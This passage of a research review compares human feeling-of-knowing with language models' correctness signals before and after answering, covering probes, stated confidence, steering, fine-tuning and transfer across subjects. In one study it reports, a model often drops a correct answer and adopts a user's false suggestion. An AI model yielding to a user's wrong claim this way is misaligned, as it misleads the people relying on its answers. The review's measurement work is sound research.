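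KF's case was persuasive because it contradicted a clear prediction of the dominant theory. The one-monitor account of FOK and confidence makes no such prediction unless researchers specify the monitor's inputs. Patients with normal recognition, intact confidence and inaccurate FOK could still have a shared monitor that has lost some of the information it needs for FOK. The critics' conclusion is closer to the defenders' than it first appears. Chater doubts that double dissociation is a generally reliable way to reveal the structure of the mind, but he recommends judging each case on its merits and alongside other evidence.

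The most useful additional evidence on FOK and confidence would show which clues patients use. Researchers could make some questions more familiar by showing their words beforehand, then check whether FOK rises as much in patients as in healthy people. If it does, but the patients' FOK is still inaccurate, they probably judge familiarity normally and lack other useful information. If a separate test shows that patients recognise the repeated words but their FOK doesn't change, the problem is more likely to be in how they use familiarity to judge FOK. Separate monitors would become the better explanation if the same patients still used the speed and ease of their answers normally when rating their confidence. These tests are indirect, because researchers can't record and change the information behind each of a patient's judgements as they can in a language model.

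## What do language models register about correctness before and after they answer?

Before language models write the first token of an answer, they carry information about whether it will be correct, and they usually carry a little more once the answer is complete. Hidden states from before the answer predict much of the later signal, as one would expect if both signals mostly reflected how hard the question is. The earlier signal only loosely matches the feeling of knowing in humans, because it doesn't follow a failed attempt to recall the answer.

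### Is a pre-answer signal a feeling of knowing?

Unlike an FOK test, a pre-answer score covers every question, including those the model is about to answer correctly. These easy questions raise the AUROC, so an AUROC of 0.70 for a model's pre-answer signal is not equivalent to 0.70 for a person's FOK.

The hidden state at the end of a question may also already contain the answer. A pre-answer probe would then measure something closer to confidence in an answer the model has not yet written. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked for such early answers in two small models, using school science questions with four options. They trained probes to identify the winning option at several points between the end of the list of options and the model's answer.

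The probes could already identify the winner from the middle layers at the line break after the last option, before the prompt asked for an answer. When the researchers shuffled the letters A to D but left the options in the same order, probes at the line break could still identify the position of the winning option, but not its new letter. They could identify the letter only just before the model wrote it.

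However, a probe can find information that has little influence on the answer. Wong and colleagues copied the part of the hidden state that their probes used from one prompt into an altered version of that prompt. Copying it at the line break had almost no effect on the model's output, but copying it at the last token before the answer had a large effect. The signal at the line break may therefore be a by-product, or a provisional result that the model has to process further.

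The prompts also included the answer options, so these results may not extend to open-ended questions. A hidden state could plausibly hold a one-word fact before the model writes it, but is much less likely to hold the result of a long calculation the model has not done yet. Pre-answer scores are therefore probably closer to retrospective confidence when the answer is a simple fact, and closer to forecasts when the model has to work the answer out.

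### P(IK) and P(True)

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced two widely used estimates. P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", estimates from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. For P(True), which comes after an answer, the researcher shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is true, and records the probability the model gives to "true".

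P(IK) is broader than FOK because it reflects both what the model remembers and whether it can find the answer in the text in front of it. Kadavath and colleagues asked a model with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and its P(IK) was 18%. When they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%.

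Similarly, a post-answer estimate can apply to statements the model didn't write. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024) describes one probe that predicts from a question whether the model will answer truthfully, and another that predicts whether a given statement is true, whoever wrote it. People rating their confidence can use private clues, such as how quickly the answer came to mind, whereas a model that reads its answer back may be judging it much as it would judge someone else's.

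### Stated confidence before and after answering

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, compared signals before and after answering in seven models, using nine sets of questions about facts, logic and mathematics. Two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are closed. Outsiders can't read their hidden states, so Kale used only their stated confidence. The other five were open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

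Each model first saw a question with instructions to consider its complexity and possible ways of failing, without solving it, and then to give a percentage chance of success. The model then answered the question and gave the percentage chance that its answer was correct.

Kale calls the first percentage FOK and the second JOL, but the second is retrospective confidence, so findings about human JOLs are not evidence about it.

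These are the AUROCs for stated confidence before and after answering:

| Model | Facts | Logic | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.57 before, 0.61 after | 0.68 before, 0.69 after | 0.72 before, 0.75 after |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.66 before, 0.70 after | 0.77 before, 0.70 after | 0.50 before, 0.79 after |
| Average of five open models | 0.61 before, 0.66 after | 0.56 before, 0.59 after | 0.59 before, 0.62 after |

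The largest improvement was in mathematics, where the average for the two closed models rose from 0.61 to 0.77. But nearly all of that came from Claude, whose forecasts were no better than chance before it worked on the problems. For GPT-5.4 and the open models, the improvement was about 0.03.

Kale's conclusion that confidence is consistently better after answering is slightly too strong. Claude's AUROC for logic fell from 0.77 to 0.70, although the uncertainty is large enough that the decline may not be real. Its calibration error for facts rose from 0.07 to 0.08.

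The calibration results call for particular caution because Kale selected questions so that neither right nor wrong answers exceeded 65% of the total. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it will look overconfident by 25 percentage points in a sample where only 65% of its answers are right. Such selection affects AUROC much less.

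A second paper, Kale's *Beyond Calibration* (2026), also tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and uses the same names for the two kinds of confidence. Its AUROCs in English match those in the table to two decimal places, although it describes a different selection of questions, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence. In both papers, Claude's calibration error in logic is 0.34 before answering, but after answering it falls to 0.27 in one and rises to 0.47 in the other.

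The second paper adds evidence from Marathi, an Indian language. Translating the English questions into Marathi changed calibration error by at most about 0.05. Native speakers also wrote 201 questions about local events, and on these both models' judgements were much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Confidence after answering again had a small advantage, though both judgements were poor. GPT-5.4's AUROC was 0.52 before answering and 0.58 after, and Claude's was 0.56 before and 0.62 after.

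Kale also had two people sort 200 wrong answers by the type of mistake. For answers with invented facts, average confidence was 84% before answering and 76% after. This suggests that misplaced confidence is often present before the answer and remains afterward. But answers were put in this category only if the model stated the invention confidently, which partly explains the high confidence. The change in confidence did not reliably distinguish the types of mistake.

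*LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (Cao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) collected stated confidence from nine models before and after they answered 100 questions, and also called the later rating JOL. Gemini 3 Flash's confidence predicted correctness better before answering (AUROC 0.82) than after (0.74). Gemma 4 showed the more usual pattern, with 0.53 before and 0.66 after. With only 100 questions, chance could explain Gemini's result, but there is little reason to assume that every model judges itself better after answering.

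### How much do the two signals overlap?

Cao and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict correctness from both stated scores. Using both raised the AUROC only slightly for Gemini, from 0.82 with the better single score to 0.83, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 0.75 with confidence after answering alone to 0.76. The gain was larger for Gemma, from 0.66 to 0.70.

A program then used the classifier's scores to control how much work Claude did. If the scores suggested that an answer was wrong, the program made Claude try again, up to four attempts in all, and a final step chose among the answers. Accuracy rose from 48.3% to 56.9% across 1,859 questions. Without this program, the nine models did not consistently reason for longer or shorter when their confidence was low. Controlling effort is one of the main functions of the feeling of knowing in people, but the models could report useful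 confidence without using it for this purpose.

Removing either judgement reduced accuracy in a test by Cao and colleagues, but the differences are too small to support their claim that the two judgements complement each other. The full program got 47 of the 100 test questions right, compared with 45 without the earlier judgement and 42 without the later one. Both lower scores fall within the full program's 95% interval of 37 to 57.

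Probes provide a more detailed comparison. Kale trained separate probes on the hidden states of the five open models at the end of each confidence prompt. The pre-answer states therefore came after an instruction to assess the chance of success, not directly after the question, so a probe on them may partly detect a self-assessment that the prompt asked for.

The probes distinguished right from wrong answers better than the models' stated confidence did. On average, even the pre-answer probes beat the confidence the models stated after answering, by about 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC depending on the subject. Only the probes were trained with an answer key, so their advantage doesn't show that the models were withholding information.

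Kale tested every eighth layer and found that calibration was usually best around layers 16 to 24. In the model-by-model results, pre-answer and post-answer probes can be compared at the same layer and on the same subject in 57 cases. The post-answer probe had the higher AUROC in 50 of these, including all 19 for logic. The exceptions included two of the three layers tested on facts in the smallest Qwen model. One pre-answer AUROC in another Qwen model was 0.33, far below both chance and the neighbouring layer's value, so it probably reflects a failed fit or a mistake in the table.

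Kale then tested whether pre-answer states could predict what the post-answer probe would find. The method has two steps:

1. Train a post-answer probe on right and wrong answers, and record the probability of correctness that it gives each answer.
2. Train a second predictor, using only pre-answer states, to reproduce those probabilities.

Once trained, this "distilled" predictor needs no answer. The table shows how well it and the two ordinary probes separated right answers from wrong ones:

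| Subject | Pre-answer probe | Distilled predictor | Post-answer probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

By these averages, the distilled predictor closed 58% of the gap between the two probes for facts, 72% for logic and 53% for mathematics. Kale reports 66%, 59% and 32%, perhaps because the percentages were calculated for each model before averaging.

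The distilled predictor could only use information already present before the answer. The ordinary pre-answer probe used the same hidden states but extracted less from them. It was trained only on whether each answer was right or wrong, while the distilled predictor was trained on graded probabilities, which can distinguish a right answer that was nearly wrong from a safe one. More than half of the apparent benefit of answering was therefore due to a limitation of the pre-answer probe. Some of the improvement may also come from the different method Kale used to fit the distilled predictor.

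The related claim that distillation needs very little data is less convincing. The distilled predictor did better than an ordinary pre-answer probe when each learned from 25 examples. But Kale had trained the post-answer probe that supplied its targets on the full training set, so the distilled predictor indirectly benefited from many more labelled answers.

This overlap doesn't show that the two signals come from one mechanism. One part of a model could respond to how obscure a question is, while a separate part checks the finished answer. Because obscure questions usually get worse answers, the first part's signal could predict much of the second's. Kale's result fits both one monitor with better information after the answer and two monitors that respond to the same difficulty.

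### Forecasting success on harder problems

If pre-answer signals mostly reflect difficulty, it matters whose difficulty they reflect. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) studied this question with probes that predict success in mathematics and programming. The probes used hidden states from the last few tokens of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning.

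For one 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, a probe of the model's hidden states predicted whether it would answer correctly with an average AUROC of 0.80 across three tests. A classifier that saw only which words were in the question averaged 0.72. The hidden states added some useful information, but much of the probe's success came from features of the question that anyone could read.

One set of competition problems came with difficulty ratings based on students' results. Probes of the models' hidden states predicted these ratings better (correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) than they predicted the models' own success rates (0.40 to 0.64). Still, probes trained on a model's own results predicted its failures better than the student ratings did, so the hidden states also held some information specific to the model.

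Forecasts became less accurate when the model reasoned more. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with adjustable reasoning effort, answered 60% of these competition problems correctly at the low setting and 84% at the high one, while the AUROC of the pre-answer probe fell from 0.79 to 0.69. Longer reasoning may make success depend more on what happens after the probe reads the hidden state. The remaining failures may also be harder to predict because the obvious ones are gone.

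Lugoloobi and colleagues also tried a nonlinear probe, a small neural network that can combine the numbers in a hidden state in more complicated ways than a weighted sum. At the high setting, its average AUROC across three mathematics tests was 0.76, compared with 0.64 for the linear probe. They suggest that the information was still present but had become harder for a linear probe to find. Separate results for each test make this interpretation doubtful:

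| Test | Questions | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.855 | 0.823 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.680 | 0.610 |
| AIME | 30 | 0.375 | 0.858 |

The nonlinear probe was worse on both large tests. Its advantage came entirely from AIME, a difficult competition on which the model answered about 93% of the 30 questions correctly. The model missed only about two questions, so the AUROC depended almost entirely on how the probe ranked those two. A nonlinear probe may recover information that a linear one misses, but two failures are too few to show it.

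Lugoloobi and colleagues used the forecasts, along with cost, to choose which of five models or settings would get each problem. On MATH, this matched the accuracy of the most expensive option at about 70% lower cost. As with Claude's retries, a program outside the model made the decision.

### A signal about the question or about the answer

Post-answer signals can have an advantage even if both signals come from the same process. Language models often choose tokens partly at random, so a model may answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. A pre-answer score that perfectly separated the easy half from the hard half would have this AUROC:

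AUROC = (0.8 × 0.8) + ½ × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.80

The first term covers pairs in which the right answer came from the easy half and the wrong one from the hard half. The second covers ties, where both came from the same half. The score can't do better because it is the same for successful and unsuccessful attempts at the same question. A score taken after the answer could in principle reach 1.

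In Kale's experiments, the models always chose the most probable token, which removed this randomness. The prompt therefore determined the answer, so the model received no new information while writing it. The higher AUROC of the post-answer probes means that working through the answer made existing information easier to extract.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) gives an example of a pre-answer signal that seems to concern the question more than the answer. The study used a model that passes hidden states through the same layers several times. It trained a probe on the hidden states before the answer to predict which option the model would choose. On 155 wrong answers, the probe's prediction matched the correct option 70% of the time and the model's actual choice only 17%.

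A probe trained on mostly right answers may learn to identify the right option, so this result does not establish that the model knew the right answer and then gave a wrong one. In pairs of answers where the model had chosen different options for the same question, the probe matched each answer's own option 54% of the time, which was not distinguishable from chance. The probe had found information about the question but did not reliably predict which answer the model was going to give.

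Confidence after answering may also depend more on the question than on the answer. When Cao and colleagues had a model attempt the same problem several times, its stated confidence barely changed, with a typical standard deviation of 0.05 across attempts, compared with 0.27 across different problems. Some of this stability may have arisen because the model saw its earlier answers and confidence scores, or because it repeated an answer. But if confidence mainly reflects how difficult the question is, it will resemble a forecast made before answering.

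### A missing comparison between probes

A more direct test of whether the signals share a representation would be to train a probe on pre-answer states and apply it unchanged to post-answer states, then do the reverse. A brief search found no study that reports this test or compares the directions the two probes use. Kale trained both kinds of probe but tested each only at its own position. The distilled predictor doesn't test this either, because it learns new weights for the pre-answer states, which could be very different from the post-answer probe's weights.

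A probe trained on hidden states from before the answer could transfer poorly to those from after it even if the two signals are the same, because the later states also reflect the answer's wording, its length and the new prompt, which the probe was not trained to handle. Good transfer would be stronger evidence for a shared representation. But that representation might only encode the question's difficulty, and the model could still have a separate process for checking its answer.

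## Have a model's confidence signals been changed separately?

Researchers have changed what a model knows without a matching change in its feeling of knowing, and they have raised and lowered its stated confidence by editing its hidden states. But none of the studies described here has impaired a model's monitoring before an answer but not after it, or the reverse. In the closest result, training that improved one judgement did not reliably improve another, though the two judgements differed in more than their timing.

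### Tracing a judgement made before the answer

In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models, before they tried a question, whether they could answer it correctly. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Fu and colleagues call this feeling of knowing (FOK), but like other pre-answer scores it covers every question, so it is a broader prospective judgement.

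To find the layers that the judgement depends on, they used causal tracing, a method from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng and colleagues, 2022). It has four steps:

1. Ask the model whether it can answer the question, and save its hidden states and its judgement.
2. Ask again, but corrupt the tokens that name the subject of the question, which disrupts the judgement.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, this time putting back the original hidden state at one layer.
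4. Measure how far the yes-or-no judgement recovers, then do the same for every other layer.

If the judgement recovers, the restored hidden state holds information that the judgement needs. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, recovery was strongest about two thirds of the way through the layers, whereas Meng and colleagues had located the recall of facts about one third of the way through. Rewording the yes-or-no question made little difference. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the peak stayed at layer 20 or 21 of 28 across six wordings tested on 40 questions.

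Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that the judgement is about the model's knowledge rather than part of recalling it. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the figure for facts comes from different models and the two peaks may also belong to different parts of the prompt. When Fu and colleagues tested the parts separately, they found that restoring tokens in the question helped mainly in early and middle layers, while restoring tokens after the question helped mainly in late ones. A model produces its output from the last token of the prompt, so late layers near that token will matter for almost any output, whether it is a judgement or a fact.

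The tracing also shows where the model makes the judgement, but not what makes it accurate. In examples from the 14-billion-parameter model, the late signal appeared whether the model said yes or no and whether or not it could answer the question. Many of the brain imaging studies have the same limitation.

### Knowledge without a matching feeling of knowing

Fu and colleagues' training experiments are closer to a lesion study, because they changed the model and measured what happened to its judgement. In one condition, they fine-tuned models on facts, which means that they continued the models' training on questions and their answers. In another, they trained only the yes-or-no judgement. The table shows the changes in the share of questions answered correctly, in percentage points, and in the AUROC of the judgement:

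| Model | Accuracy after fact training | AUROC after fact training | Accuracy after judgement training | AUROC after judgement training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +2 | −0.016 | −14 | +0.213 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +6 | −0.035 | +2 | +0.255 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +12 | −0.220 | +3 | +0.038 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +7 | −0.042 | +2 | +0.088 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +6 | +0.004 | +1 | +0.030 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +4 | −0.026 | 0 | +0.010 |
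| Llama-3.1-8B | +2 | −0.038 | +1 | +0.045 |

Training on facts raised accuracy in all seven models and lowered the AUROC of their FOK judgements in six. Training the FOK judgements raised their AUROC in all seven, usually with little effect on accuracy. Knowledge and FOK can therefore change separately, but these results do not show whether FOK and retrospective confidence can.

Most of the declines are small, and the two smallest models started with AUROCs of only 0.52 and 0.53, so they had almost no monitoring accuracy to lose. The size of the effect also depends heavily on the training set-up. In the 7-billion-parameter model, AUROC fell by 0.04 in this comparison, by 0.14 in a supplementary one and by 0.17 in the main experiment. The 14-billion-parameter model's AUROC rose slightly in both tests.

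Fu and colleagues also separated the judgement from knowledge without further training, by adding text before the question. They used a version of the 7-billion-parameter model whose judgement they had already trained, and removed any added text that contained the answer. With no added text, the average score was 0.60 and the model answered 41% of the questions correctly. Related but wrong sentences raised the score to 0.77, and unrelated words lowered it to 0.18, while accuracy barely changed, at 40% and 42% respectively.

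This resembles the human finding that familiar cues raise the feeling of knowing without improving memory. It doesn't show that language models are naturally prone to the same illusion, because Fu and colleagues didn't compare their model with one whose judgement they hadn't trained.

### Did the same training spare confidence after answering?

In their main experiment, Fu and colleagues also scored the probability that the model gave to the words of its own answer. This isn't the same as asking the model how confident it is, but it does depend on the answer, so it can stand in for a post-answer signal. They tested two kinds of fact training on the 7-billion-parameter model. Ordinary training used standard questions and answers. The gentler kind let the model write its own responses, replaced only the wrong answers within them and trained the model only on the answers. These are the results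 on 1,000 questions that the model had not trained on:

| Measure | Before training | After ordinary training | After gentler training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 67% | 55% | 68% |
| AUROC of the judgement before answering | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| AUROC of the answer's probability | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

Ordinary training brought both signals close to chance. It also made the model worse at questions outside the training set, so a loss of knowledge could explain some of the decline. The gentler training is more informative because the model's accuracy on these questions stayed about the same. Both signals still became less accurate, with a larger drop for the answer's probability (0.16) than for the judgement made beforehand (0.09).

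The larger loss is not good evidence of a selective impairment. Fu and colleagues don't report testing whether the two losses differ, and the training directly changes the probabilities the model assigns to different answers, so it could distort that score without affecting any self-monitoring.

They then trained the pre-answer judgement, which raised its AUROC from 0.60 to 0.77. They don't report how well the answer's probability predicted correctness afterwards, so we can't tell whether the training improved that signal too.

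Another of their results fits the one-monitor account. They showed the model increasing amounts of its own written reasoning on 440 mathematics problems and asked for the same yes-or-no judgement each time. AUROC was 0.60 with only the question, 0.67 with half of the reasoning and 0.91 with all of it. A single trained judgement can be a weak forecast or a much better check on finished work, depending on how much of its reasoning the model has seen.

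### Editing confidence after an answer

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) intervened directly on stated confidence in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* to find out whether a model works out its confidence only when asked or already forms an estimate as it finishes the answer. Their main experiments used trivia questions and Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The prompt contained the question and the model's own answer, followed by a line break and later a request to choose a confidence category.

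In one experiment, they compared hidden states from high-confidence and low-confidence trials to find the direction in which they differed. They then pushed the hidden state at a single token along that direction, a technique called steering. The effect depended on the token:

- **The last token before the answer:** Steering had no effect on stated confidence.
- **The line break after the answer:** Steering raised or lowered stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25.
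- **The token after that line break:** Steering had no effect.
- **The last token before the confidence report:** Steering worked, but most strongly in layers 30 to 35.

A model's hidden state at any point in the prompt can't depend on text that comes later. Gemma's hidden state at the line break therefore couldn't reflect the question about its confidence, yet it influenced the confidence Gemma reported. The later peak at the end of the prompt suggests that the model stores an estimate just after the answer and retrieves it when asked.

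Kumaran and colleagues checked this by copying hidden states from one question to another. When they copied the state at the line break from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence one, stated confidence went down, although the question and answer stayed the same. Copying the state from another high-confidence trial did not lower it. The state at the line break therefore seems to carry information about confidence as well as the content of the answer.

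They also tried the closest equivalent of a lesion, replacing the hidden state at the line break with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials. This ablation removed whatever was specific to the current answer and partly disrupted the model's confidence reports. The same ablation one token later had no effect.

The ablation changed retrospective confidence, but the experiment shows only half of the dissociation found in humans because it didn't test whether a prospective judgement would change too. Kumaran and colleagues also measured how much the confidence reports changed, but not whether they became less accurate.

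The lack of any effect just before the answer is some evidence that retrospective confidence isn't simply a forecast the model made at that point and carried forward. If it were, altering the forecast should have altered the report. But the model can attend directly to the question at later tokens, so it could have estimated the question's difficulty again after the answer, or used an estimate stored at an earlier token.

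In Gemma, which has about 60 layers, the strongest effect at the line break came about 40% of the way through, compared with about two thirds for the pre-answer judgement that Fu and colleagues studied in Qwen. This difference does not show that the two judgements form at different depths, because the two teams used different models, methods and tokens. Even within Gemma, the best layer for steering moved by about ten layers when Kumaran and colleagues chose another token.

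### Confidence after answering is not one signal

If researchers impaired retrospective confidence, they would still have to specify which kind. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) measured four signals in the same conversations: stated confidence, the probability of the answer's words, a probe of the hidden states, and P(True), the model's estimate of the probability that its own answer is true. In each conversation, a model answered a trivia question, a simulated user replied, and the model answered again. The user might, for example, repeat the question, or say the answer was wrong and suggest a false one. Tran trained the probe only on first answers and did not adjust it afterwards.

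The table shows how the signals changed in Qwen2.5-7B over about 200 questions:

| Signal | Average change after asking again | Average change after a false suggestion | AUROC before the false suggestion | AUROC after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | −0.10 | −0.17 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Probability of the answer | +0.14 | +0.02 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Probe | +0.15 | −0.03 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| P(True) | +0.01 | −0.26 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

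When the user simply asked again, stated confidence fell while the answer's probability and the probe score rose. A false suggestion made the probability and the probe score much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones but left P(True) as accurate as before. These signals seem to dissociate, but only within retrospective confidence, because all four came after an answer.

Part of the explanation may be that the answers themselves changed. Qwen got 59% of the questions right before the false suggestion and 44% afterwards, often because it adopted the user's answer. A model can easily repeat words the user has just supplied, so it may give them a high probability whether or not they are true.

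Tran found a different pattern in other models. Stated confidence fell consistently only in Qwen2.5-7B, and in Phi-4 it rose after every kind of reply. When Tran asked four other models again, the answer's probability rose in three, but the average probe score fell in three. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe score rose for answers that stayed wrong, so Tran suggested that it tracks the answer a model sticks to rather than the correct one. On questions held out from the probe's training, this result held for Qwen2.5-7B and, with cleaned-up answers, for Llama-3-8B, but not reliably for the other four models tested. The comparison of signals was also exploratory. Of the two hypotheses Tran registered in advance, one failed and the other was inconclusive.

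Tran describes two other papers that separate stated confidence from correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), Kumaran had models answer a question, state their confidence and later decide whether to give the answer to a user. According to Tran, stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Steering along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed how often the models withheld answers.

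The other paper is Miao and Ungar's *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026). According to Tran, they found that the direction a probe uses to predict accuracy is nearly orthogonal to the direction behind stated confidence, meaning that the two are almost at right angles. A short calculation shows why that matters for steering. Suppose that a linear probe with weights *a* gives the hidden state *h* a score of *a* · *h*. If a researcher moves the hidden state a distance *s* along another direction *b*, the score becomes:

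*a* · (*h* + *s* *b*) = *a* · *h* + *s* (*a* · *b*)

When the directions are at right angles, *a* · *b* is zero, so a researcher could change stated confidence at that layer without changing the probe's score there. Miao and Ungar used steering to bring stated confidence closer to the probe's estimate.

Right angles are weaker evidence for separate processes than they may seem. In a hidden state of 4,000 numbers, two directions chosen at random typically have a cosine of about 0.016, where 0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction. Two scores can also rise and fall together across questions even if their directions are at right angles, because one property of the question, such as its difficulty, may shift the hidden state along both. The separation found here is also between accuracy and stated confidence, not between judgements made before and after an answer.

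### Withdrawing answers and asking for help

Comparing many models is another way to look for separate abilities, much as psychologists compare individuals. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, gave 20 models a set of 524 questions in six tasks. In five of the tasks, the model answered and then chose whether to keep or withdraw its answer. Cacioli scored retrospective monitoring as the difference between two rates:

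withdrawal difference = share of wrong answers withdrawn − share of right answers withdrawn

The sixth task had 72 questions and tested what Cacioli calls prospective regulation. For each question, the model first chose whether to answer directly, request a hint or decline. A correct answer earned full credit without a hint and half credit with one. Declining earned a quarter of the credit, and a wrong direct answer earned none.

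Across the 20 models, the withdrawal difference had a correlation of 0.17 with the share of questions answered directly. The 95% interval runs from −0.29 to 0.57, so the result is compatible with no relation and with a fairly strong one. Cacioli acknowledges this and relies more on individual models:

| Model | Withdrawal difference (percentage points) | Questions answered directly |
|---|---|---|
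| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.4 | 98.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.6 | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.9 | 98.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.9 | 36.1% |

Cacioli concludes that Sonnet and GPT-5.4 monitor their answers without regulating their choices beforehand, that Gemma does the reverse, and that Haiku does both.

However, the share of questions a model answers directly doesn't measure how accurately it predicts its own success. Suppose two models each ask for help with 20 of 100 questions, but one asks about the 20 it would have got wrong and the other picks 20 at random. Both answer 80% directly, but only the first predicts its own success better than chance.

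The scoring makes the rate of direct answers even harder to interpret. A hint can earn at most half credit, so a model should answer directly whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. Sonnet's score of 0.91 on this task implies that it would have failed only six or seven of the 72 questions. With perfect foresight, it would still have answered about 90% directly, so its actual rate of 98.6% is close to what excellent monitoring would produce. Gemma's low rate may only show that it is cautious. Cacioli avoided using the rates of asking for hints and declining because general caution could affect them, but the three rates add up to 100%, so caution affects the rate of direct answers too.

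The withdrawal difference is unreliable when a model makes few mistakes. Sonnet's largest difference, 93 points, came from a task in which it answered 97.7% of 88 questions correctly, so only two answers were wrong. If the overall figure weights the five tasks equally, it would fall from 39.4 to 26 points without that task. The correlation also compares judgements about different questions, a weakness it shares with the patient studies. Cacioli found a separation between the tendency to withdraw wrong answers and the willingness to answer without help.

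### Training one judgement at a time

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, came closest to changing a pre-answer and a post-answer judgement separately. They trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B on two tasks. In the confidence task, the model answers a question and then gives its confidence as a number from 0 to 1. In the comparison task, it sees two questions, chooses the one it is more confident about, then answers both.

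Steyvers and colleagues based the training targets on each model's own consistency. They had the model answer every training question ten times and recorded how often it gave its most common answer. For the confidence task, the target was the model's actual success rate at that level of consistency. For the comparison task, the target was the question the model had answered more consistently.

The training covered expert knowledge, mathematics and trivia, and the tests covered common misconceptions, medicine and law. The table gives GPT-4.1-mini's average changes, with 95% intervals. The comparison score uses only pairs of questions in which the model answered one correctly and the other incorrectly. It is the share of those pairs in which the model, before answering, chose the question it then got right, so it is on the same scale as AUROC.

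| Training | AUROC of confidence after answering | Comparison score before answering |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence task only | +0.05 (0.02 to 0.07) | 0.00 (−0.02 to 0.03) |
| Comparison task only | −0.02 (−0.04 to 0.01) | +0.05 (0.01 to 0.09) |

Each kind of training improved the judgement it targeted but not the other. This pattern resembles a double dissociation, with improvements in place of impairments. Llama showed broadly the same lack of transfer.

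Results for the separate subjects are less consistent. After training on the confidence task, GPT-4.1-mini's comparison score rose from 0.66 to 0.74 in medicine and from 0.70 to 0.74 in law, but fell from 0.47 to 0.44 for misconceptions. Training on the comparison task itself lowered the law score to 0.66, so training on the confidence task worked better for legal questions.

Training GPT-4.1-mini on both tasks together made its confidence on the new subjects more accurate than training on the confidence task alone, and made it better at choosing the question with the more consistent answers. Llama's confidence also became more accurate, but its choices were slightly worse than after training on comparisons alone (0.66 instead of 0.69). Steyvers and colleagues suggest that joint training can lead some models to share information about uncertainty between tasks.

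They interpret the lack of transfer as a difference between rating one answer and ranking two questions. It is equally possible that timing explains it, because the rating came after an answer and the ranking came before one. The design can't separate these explanations, since no condition included a rating before the answer or a ranking after it.

The training may also have changed only how the models report their uncertainty, not how they monitor it. A model could have a single internal estimate of its uncertainty, learn to turn it into a number and still be unable to use it to choose between two questions. Training on either task would then fail to transfer to the other, even though both judgements depend on the same estimate.

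## Do a language model's correctness signals carry over from one subject to another?

A language model's correctness signals carry over only partly from one subject to another. A pre-answer probe trained on trivia can also predict success on other factual questions and on simple sums, but it does little better than chance on multi-step word problems. Models' confidence after answering separates right answers from wrong ones better in some subjects than in others, and science is often among the weakest. In humans, confidence has been found to carry over better than FOK, but none of the studies described here tests this in language models by comparing how far the two signals carry over in the same models and on the same questions.

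### From trivia to cities, sums and word problems

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained pre-answer probes on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They averaged the hidden states at the end of the questions that a model went on to answer correctly, did the same for the questions it got wrong, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. A new question's score is its position along that direction. They found the direction using trivia questions, then applied it unchanged to five other sets:

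| Test questions | AUROC across the six models |
|---|---|
| Trivia not used in training | 0.73 to 0.83 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68 to 0.83 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73 to 0.88 |
| Simple sums, such as 5 plus 2 | 0.78 to 0.86 |
| Which country won an Olympic gold medal | 0.59 to 0.77 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.50 to 0.60 |

The wording of the questions doesn't explain this transfer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained a classifier on a separate model's numerical summary of each question's text. This classifier usually beat the probe on trivia, but its AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.71 on cities and between 0.34 and 0.53 on sums. The hidden states therefore seem to hold information about the model's own chances of answering correctly that carries over better than features of the text.

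For factual questions, a model's correctness signal may reflect how familiar a name is. Among the people whose birth years one model got right, Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had the highest scores. Familiarity also raises the feeling of knowing in people, but it is a less obvious explanation for success at arithmetic.

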